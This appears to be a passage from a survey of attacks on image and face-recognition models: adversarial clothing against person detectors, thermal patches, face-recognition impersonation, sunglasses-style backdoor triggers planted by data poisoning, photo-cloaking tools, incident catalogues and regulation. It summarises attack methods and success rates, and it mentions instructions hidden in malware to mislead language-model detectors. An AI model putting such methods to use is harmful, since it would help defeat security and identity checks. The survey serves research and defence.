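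Movement and viewing angle also cause problems for attackers. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2019) reports that, in videos of people walking outdoors, a shirt designed to allow for creases worked 47% of the time, compared with 17% for an earlier patch printed on the same style of shirt. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), Hu, Huang and colleagues found that a change of camera angle could stop such patches from working, so they covered whole garments with a pattern instead.

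Newer detectors resist old patches better. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) describes a test of 280 patches on 28 detectors, in which the most recent detectors, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, were the most robust. But patches designed using the larger versions of these two were the best at fooling other detectors.

Attacks have improved too. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a camouflage shirt and trousers designed to defeat detectors. In digital tests on ten detectors, including YOLO26, a 2026 model, the design had an average success rate of 86.2%, compared with 12.6% for the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. These tests placed a computer-generated person in street scenes recorded for research on self-driving cars, so the view differs from that of a camera high on a wall. Wang and colleagues also made the clothes and report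 that the real garments worked at various distances and angles.

Clothing that hides a person from a detector in single pictures may fail on video. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* that patterns designed frame by frame don't keep a person hidden as they walk and their clothes move. The researchers instead designed shirts, trousers and hats for whole walking sequences, and the printed versions reliably suppressed detection indoors and outdoors.

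### Cameras that detect heat

Many cameras used at night record heat instead of visible light, so a pattern printed only in coloured ink is little use against them. Attackers can instead use materials that look colder than the body. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that cold patches with smooth, curved shapes hid people from infrared detectors in 92.59% of physical tests. In digital tests on nine models, patches made for one detector also worked well against others.

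An operator could combine visible and thermal cameras so that clothing has to fool both. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothes designed to fool both. Five volunteers wore them in groups of two to four, and the clothes evaded several detectors that combined the two kinds of image in different ways.

Some garments can also stay inactive until the wearer activates them with heat, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026). A guard who watched the person on camera beforehand would see the detector working normally.

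### Commercial face recognition

Attackers of commercial face-recognition products usually have to rely on transfer. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed face patch that fooled both the model used to design it and a different one. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) demonstrates dodging attacks on commercial face-recognition cameras, using patterns shown on a phone screen. The attacker made the patterns using surrogate models, so needed no access to the cameras' software.

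Impersonation is harder because systems often check for a live face as well as a matching one. *Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage trick that uses a reflection to make a ghostly figure appear. Here, the reflection adds another person's features to the attacker's face in the camera image. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source face-recognition models and could also evade software that checks for fake or blended faces. It requires equipment between the face and the camera, which would be hard to use at a staffed border gate but easier at an unattended door.

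A different attack uses a small set of face images chosen to match as many people as possible together. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) points out that some identity checks run on services anyone can buy, such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one they use, so an attacker can buy the same service and use it to choose the faces. When the system's false match rate was 1 in 10,000, the chosen faces succeeded 2 to 8 times as often as random faces with 5 to 30 attempts.

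The attacker would still be unlikely to get into any one account. At that false match rate, 30 random faces would get into a given account about 0.3% of the time, and eight times that is only 2.4%. But an attacker who could try 1,000 accounts, and did not care which ones opened, might get into about 24. Limiting the attempts on each account would not be enough to stop them, so the operator would also have to notice the same faces being tried on many accounts.

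### Backdoors in face recognition

An attacker who can add pictures to the training set may not need specially designed glasses. Xinyun Chen and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), used a collection of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. They pasted purple sunglasses onto pictures of various faces and labelled every picture as the same chosen person. A network with 57 of these pictures in its training set identified about 90% of faces with the sunglasses as that person. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, and different glasses did not set off the backdoor.

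The 57 poisoned pictures were only about 0.01% of the collection. But the average person in it had fewer than 500 pictures, so the poisoned ones probably made up at least a tenth of those labelled as the victim. Someone who looked through those pictures could have found the poisoned ones easily, unless the attacker used the fainter sunglasses that Chen and colleagues also tested.

Real glasses worked less consistently. Five friends of the researchers posed in them from five angles. For two of the friends, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to work every time with real sunglasses, but for the others it sometimes failed even with 200. Reading glasses, which cover less of the face, were less effective.

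*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati et al., 2020) tested seven everyday triggers on ten volunteers. With a quarter of the training pictures poisoned, sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, white tape and two temporary tattoos each worked at least 98% of the time on one common network. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the network relied mainly on the middle of the face. When the team digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the success rate rose to 99%.

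Wenger and colleagues' experiment and Chen and colleagues' needed similar numbers of poisoned pictures, even though these made up very different shares of the training data. Wenger and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the data, compared with Chen and colleagues' 0.01%. But Wenger and colleagues' training set had only about 430 clean pictures, so 15–25% amounts to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones.

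Four defences designed for digital triggers did badly against these objects. Activation clustering flagged 58–74% of the clean pictures but, on average, only 41–54% of the poisoned ones. Removing the pictures flagged by spectral signatures lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. STRIP missed most inputs with a trigger, and Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in any network with a tattoo or bandana trigger. Wenger and colleagues think real objects are harder to detect because they resemble things the network has already learned to represent.

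*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a later method for finding wearable triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat. In tests on a compromised network, the real trigger was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying objects one by one. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how an attacker could also target the check for a live face.

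Guards can ask people to take off hats and sunglasses, but *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, a web page about the feature-collision attack, notes that targeted poisoning needs no disguise. An attacker could even use it to get an innocent traveller flagged at an airport. The attack is harder, though, because the camera would take a new picture, as with the luggage scanner.

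### Poisoning as self-protection

Some companies collect photographs from the web to build face-recognition systems for police or the public. Fawkes, a free tool released in July 2020, slightly alters people's photographs before they post them. LowKey, released in January 2021, does much the same. Both use adversarial examples to shift a photograph's features away from the person's real ones. If a company collects only altered photographs of someone, a new, unaltered picture from a security camera should not match them. The altered photographs can work as poison without changing the network's weights, because they corrupt the collection of known faces that the system searches.

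Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested both tools on photographs of celebrities. The tools worked fairly well against an older network, which misidentified 55–77% of new pictures of protected people, compared with 8% for unprotected people. But a company can change its network at any time, and people can't change the photographs it has already copied.

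The researchers showed two ways for a company to use this advantage. It can run the public tool on photographs of other people and train its network to give the altered and original versions similar features. The trained network recognised protected people as accurately as unprotected people. The company can also use a separate detector, which identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

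The company can also wait for a better network. The original version of Fawkes, which had over 500,000 downloads by April 2021, worked only against the network it was designed to fool. An updated version released that month failed against MagFace, a network published in March. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a network adapted from CLIP, which OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

Updating the tool doesn't protect photographs already posted. The new version of Fawkes could normally fool one network every time, but it succeeded only 6% of the time when half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new. Even one unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection. Most people already have unaltered photographs online, and a company could use only those posted before the tools existed.

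These tests used tidy collections and protected one person at a time, which may have made recognition easier. But they counted only the system's first guess, while police might accept a list of 50 candidates. The argument about timing holds either way.

Researchers have since made stronger poisons. In the face-recognition test mentioned earlier, accuracy with Fowl and colleagues' poison was half what it was with a rival method. But the network's owner did nothing to counter the poison in that test, so the result doesn't answer Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' objection. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) had already proposed that people protect one another by altering photographs together, but this can't help someone if a company already has their unaltered photographs.

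Other researchers have proposed changing the face itself, with stickers, glasses or makeup. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that such methods often require special equipment or a design for one particular person. Unlike someone who has already posted a photograph, the wearer can respond to a new network by changing their glasses. This advantage disappears if the operator keeps the footage, because the wearer can't change a stored recording and the operator can run a newer network on it years later.

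### Many cameras and human eyes

According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, a surveillance system typically searches each frame and links detections over time, so a person it misses in one frame may not escape. An attacker can target this tracking too, for instance by making the software swap two people's identities.

Each extra camera gives the system another chance to detect the wearer. If clothing hid someone from each of five cameras 86.2% of the time and the results were independent, it would hide them from all five only 48% of the time. However, cameras that run the same detector would tend to fail together. Cameras with different angles or sensors give more protection than several identical cameras with the same view.

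Human review helps much more against impersonation than against evasion. An officer can compare the two faces when a system matches a visitor to the wrong entry on a watch list, but if the system misses someone, there is no alert to check. Guards may still notice the person on a live screen, but many operators use automatic detection because nobody can watch every screen.

Someone trying to evade automated surveillance also has to avoid attracting human attention. A large printed square or a lit phone screen may fool a network but still alert a guard. Camouflage clothing and patterned glasses are less conspicuous than a mask. Where masks are common, though, a person could hide much of their face with an ordinary one without knowing anything about machine learning, although it would not hide them from a person detector.

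### Whose security is at stake?

Papers in this field use "attacker" for anyone who tries to make a network fail. For Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the attacker is a person protecting their own photographs, and the "defender" is the company invading that person's privacy. Thys and colleagues warn about burglars, while Sharif and colleagues also consider shoppers who want to avoid face recognition in stores. If inconspicuous glasses defeat the system, such a shopper can plausibly claim that it failed by chance.

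In identity checks, robustness mostly benefits the public. Robustness against impersonation makes it harder for a stranger to unlock someone's phone or bank account, and it protects innocent people from false matches on a watch list.

Robustness against dodging is more contentious, because a fugitive and a protester avoiding unlawful tracking could wear the same adversarial glasses. A network that recognizes the fugitive despite the glasses would also recognize the protester, so making it more robust gives its operator more power. Whether that is desirable depends on who the operator is and what the law allows them to do.

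Weak surveillance networks don't reliably protect ordinary people from tracking, although someone who distrusts the operator might prefer them to strong ones. A citizen avoiding routine tracking has to evade the cameras every day, while a criminal may need to do so only once and can prepare for it. People who alter their photographs to defeat face recognition usually can't find out whether they succeeded, and some may post pictures they would otherwise have kept private. Police could also use software that detects altered photographs to single out the people who post them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws restricting face recognition rather than better tools for evading it.

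## Have these attacks happened, and have they held deployment back?

Outside research, attackers have fooled trained models and tampered with training data, but the confirmed cases are few and most used simple methods. None of the cases on the main public list involves a car or a medical diagnosis. Driverless taxis, medical AI and police face recognition have all spread, and there appears to be no public case of a regulator, buyer or insurer rejecting a system because of adversarial examples or data poisoning.

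### What the incident lists contain

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 version (MITRE ATLAS, 2026) labels each case as either an incident or an exercise, in which researchers or security staff attack a system to test it. Of the first 66 cases, 18 are incidents and 48 are exercises.

Eleven of the incidents mainly involve other problems, such as stolen passwords, malicious software and copied models. The other seven more closely resemble the attacks described here.

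| Target | What the attacker did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, 2016 | Users sent it abusive messages, from which it learned | Tay became abusive, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours |
| VirusTotal, a site for sharing malware samples, 2020 | Someone uploaded many mutated copies of one ransomware program | Copies that no longer ran still counted as ransomware |
| Shanghai tax office's face check, from 2018 | Two people hijacked the camera feed | They collected $77 million with the help of a fake company |
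| ID.me, a US identity-checking service, 2020–21 | One man sent forged licences and selfies, wearing the same wig in both | He collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits |
| A commercial phishing detector, 2022 | Fraudsters altered company logos on fake websites | One image model missed the sites, but other checks caught them |
| Identity checks at financial firms, 2024 | Criminals sold a tool for making fake documents and selfie videos | Buyers could use it to open fraudulent accounts |
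| Malware detectors that use language models, 2025 | A malware author hid instructions to the model inside the program | The trick failed on the models that researchers tested |

The altered logos are the clearest adversarial examples on the list, and the fraudsters seem to have made them by hand. The face-check frauds fit the term less well. ID.me's system correctly matched the selfie to the licence photo, since both showed the same man, but it accepted a forged licence.

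Only the Tay and VirusTotal cases involve poisoned data. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) doesn't count Tay as an adversarial attack in the technical sense, because ordinary people did it without any algorithm. The incident still fits the definition of data poisoning, since the users deliberately changed what the model learned. The VirusTotal uploads made harmless files look dangerous, which is a much smaller problem than making dangerous files look harmless.

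The exercises are better evidence of what attackers could do. In 2019 the security company Skylight found that adding a certain string to malicious files hid them from Cylance's antivirus software. In 2020 MITRE's own team used some kind of physical disguise or object to make a commercial face-identification service misidentify someone. Researchers at Microsoft identified 54 Android apps in which an attacker could plant a backdoor, including some used for face authentication and financial services.

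Security companies sometimes describe such demonstrations as attacks. MITRE lists Trend Micro's entry in ATLAS as an exercise, although Trend Micro says it was based on a "real-world data poisoning attack". Trend Micro's researchers had found over 8,000 exposed online repositories of packaged software, some containing AI models, and about 70% of the repositories let outsiders change their contents. An attacker could have tampered with those models, but the entry doesn't record that anyone did.

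*Data poisoning*, a guide from Vectra AI, another security company, claims that the threat is no longer theoretical, citing a case of malware in a popular model repository. Malware in a model's files can attack the computer that opens them without changing what the model has learned. Vectra AI also concedes that none of the surveys and analysts it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning happens.

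MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades of evidence for each attack technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. One real case is enough for the top grade, so the grade doesn't measure how common a technique is.

The catalogue had 33 cases in October 2025 and at least twice as many by July 2026. Most of the new cases concern language models and agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the expansion in this area. The growth is therefore poor evidence that attacks on image classifiers are becoming more common.

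### Poisoning as protest

Some people now openly try to poison AI models. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reported on a growing online movement to make future models less useful by feeding them false or corrupted material. Earlier tools such as Fawkes were meant to protect the user's own photographs, whereas these protesters want to damage the model for everyone.

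That makes their task harder than planting a backdoor, since false claims have to compete with accurate text on the same subject, and developers filter much of the data they collect. The protesters could have more success on obscure subjects. The movement is good evidence that people want to poison commercial models, but it doesn't show that any model has got worse.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

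In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that attackers rarely use the methods researchers study, because easier ones work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples.

They obtained data from a security company that used a deep-learning detector daily against phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages were unlike anything in the training set. The team looked closely at a few of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. The altered logos in MITRE's catalogue come from this study, so the two sources are not independent evidence.

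A 2021 competition supports the same conclusion. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on what they knew about phishing. The winners submitted last, and the third-placed team submitted first. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking.

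Real systems also have more than one layer of defense. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, whose first layers are designed to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on repeated queries. The filter uses deep learning mostly in its last layer, which few events reach. It doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer can't easily learn from each attempt.

Researchers have rarely studied these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the cost of human effort.

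*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also argues that simple, blind changes are a more practical way to attack network intrusion detectors than gradient-based methods. An outsider can't see a detector's weights or query it freely, and changing one property of network traffic often changes others. Similarly, activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the cars' neural networks.

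The argument is convincing for gradients but weaker for adversarial examples in general. Without using gradients, an attacker can change an input at random, keep whichever version does best, and repeat. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes such an attacker and assumes that only the search step would differ from a gradient attack. The logo forgers also exploited a weakness in an image model, and the model's owner needed a defence against them regardless of how they found that weakness.

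The effort these attacks require can also change. Since the argument was made in 2023, AI agents have become able to break some published defences by themselves. If an attacker can ask an agent to do the mathematics, not knowing how to compute a gradient is no longer much of an obstacle. The attacker would still need access to a suitable surrogate model and a reason to alter pixels rather than forge a document.

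### What the lists could miss

The phishing study covered only pages that the detector was unsure about. A strong attack could have made the detector confident that a page was safe, and the experts would then never have seen that page. The study is therefore good evidence that crude methods are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they can't yet prove their claim.

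Poisoning is even easier to miss. A model's owner who sees one strange error has little reason to suspect the training data, but a crash caused by a sticker on a road sign would leave a damaged car, camera recordings and quite possibly the sticker. The lack of known incidents is therefore stronger evidence against attacks on road signs than against poisoned datasets.

Companies may not disclose the incidents they notice. According to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), the AI Incident Database relies on contributors and on reports in established news outlets. If a bank found that its fraud detector had been poisoned and quietly retrained it, the incident would not appear there. Since 2024, MITRE has let companies share anonymised incidents with a closed group, which suggests that some would not report them publicly.

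These replies weaken the claim that poisoning is rare, but they are not evidence that it is common. Microsoft's November 2026 warning about poisoned datasets and models describes a plausible way to attack coding agents, but the public record does not show how many attackers have used it.

### What practitioners do about the risk

Surveys of people who build these systems are small and mostly old. Raff and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in 11 industries, in which only six companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models. They also cite studies in which most practitioners were unfamiliar with the subject. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in 2022 about attacks and how much these worried them. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the results, which Grosse presented at a research seminar that year, seemed to show that practitioners did not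 see most of the attacks in the literature as a problem.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveys 271 practitioners and compares the access attackers would have in practice with the access researchers assume. Every kind of attack it considers could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assume the attacker has information that outsiders seldom have. These surveys can't show how often attacks happen across an industry, and they all predate the widespread use of AI agents.

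Ignoring the problem can be a reasonable decision. Raff and colleagues compare the cost of errors in an ordinary model with the cost in a robust one. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, robustness lowers it by z, a share p of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones. The costs are then equal when

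k·p·(A − z) = (1 − p)·z

If attacks do no more harm than other mistakes, k is 1 and the equation reduces to p·A = z. A model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs should then give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to become robust.

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are on average 5.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary one. Given that loss of accuracy, with A at 95% and k at 1, using a robust network is worthwhile only if at least one input in 16 is an attack. If a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, one in about 15,000 is enough.

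The model makes robust networks look better than they are, since even the best misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to train them. Raff and colleagues account for this separately but probably overstate it. They estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, citing Mądry and colleagues, whose seven-step method takes only about eight times as much.

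Attacks on a spam filter are frequent and each does little harm, so its owner can estimate from experience both the probability of an attack (p) and the harm it causes (k). For a car's sign reader, p may be close to zero while k is very large, and nobody has measured either well enough to settle the question. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should look for cheaper protections outside the model, such as cryptographic signatures on training data. They recommend robust models only where attacks are likely and other protections aren't enough.

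### Have the weaknesses slowed deployment?

Driverless taxis are the strongest evidence against the claim that these weaknesses keep deep networks off the road. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo offers public service in 14 cities.

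Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) adds that Waymo will use $5 billion it has just raised. Stumpf describes the money as debt, so lenders are also backing the expansion.

Medical AI has spread too. By mid-2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had publicly listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for reading medical images. The list counts authorisations, though, and hospitals may hardly use some of the devices they buy. London's Metropolitan Police reported that live face recognition helped them make 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, using cameras that scanned more than three million faces.

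These figures rule out the strongest version of the claim, that the weaknesses prevent deployment. They can't show how many more systems companies would have deployed, or how much more cheaply, if neither attack existed.

Authorities have stopped or restricted AI systems for reasons other than these attacks. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police from using face recognition because of concerns about civil liberties and bias. The EU has restricted live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025 to protect fundamental rights.

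If the FDA or a hospital refused a medical product because of adversarial examples or poisoning, the public might never find out. The FDA does not normally publish the applications it turns down, and hospitals rarely explain why they reject a product. The absence of public reports is more informative for driverless taxis, because California announces when it suspends a permit.

### What the rules ask for

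Several rules now deal with these attacks, but they differ in how directly they do so.

| Rule | Adversarial examples | Data poisoning | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Named | Named | Technical documents and a formal assessment, by the maker or an outside body |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices, 2025 | Named | Named | An assessment of security risks, with the controls and tests that address them |
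| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | Not named | Not named | An approved security process, plus a risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type |
| ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles | Covers AI errors in general | Covers the quality of training data in general | A reasoned safety argument backed by test results |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and most systems that identify people by their faces. It requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The requirement also covers attacks on pretrained components, which would include a backdoored checkpoint. Makers can use their adherence to an official European standard as evidence that they comply.

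The EU AI Act's requirements were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, Article 15 could have affected companies' decisions before 2026 only if they prepared for it early. The article does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval system.

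A 2022 US law requires makers of connected medical devices to show the FDA how they will handle security flaws and to list the software in each device. The FDA can refuse to review an application that lacks this information. Its general cybersecurity guidance covers protections such as encryption and access control, which would help prevent someone from altering CT scans on a hospital network. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices adds poisoning and evasion to the threats to consider, but FDA guidance is not legally binding.

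UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It was written mainly to address hacking and vehicle software, but its list of threats includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about stickers on signs. The United States doesn't use the regulation, so Waymo's American fleet doesn't have to comply with it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is voluntary and deals mainly with unintended errors.

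None of these rules sets a minimum for robust accuracy or for the number of poisoned examples a system must withstand. A maker can comply by identifying the threat, explaining what it has done about it and showing some test results. A strict requirement would be hard to write, because no known defence stops all attacks. But without one, a buyer can't tell from a certificate how hard the system is to fool.

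### Three kinds of limit

Security weaknesses can keep a system out of use, make it more expensive, or expose its users to a risk the owner has accepted. The public record contains no clear example of a car, medical device or surveillance system that stayed out of use because of adversarial examples or data poisoning, though some companies may have dropped such projects privately.

Extra cost is more common but hard to attribute to attacks. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and hospitals pay doctors to check a network's output. Both measures make attacks harder, but they would be needed anyway because networks make ordinary mistakes. Facebook's layered spam filter is a clearer case because its first layers exist to stop deliberate attacks. The file checks that some large image datasets have added to prevent poisoning are another clear case, though they cost little.

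Many owners of these systems run the risk of an attack. Hospitals have sent scans across unencrypted internal networks, and most leading American car brands sell sign readers that seem to rely on the camera alone. A carmaker could defend that choice because most attacks failed in the road test of commercial cars. Many of the 22 companies with no staff ready for robust models may never have assessed the risk, so it is harder to say that they had accepted it. Patients, pedestrians and others who would bear the harm usually have no say in the decision.
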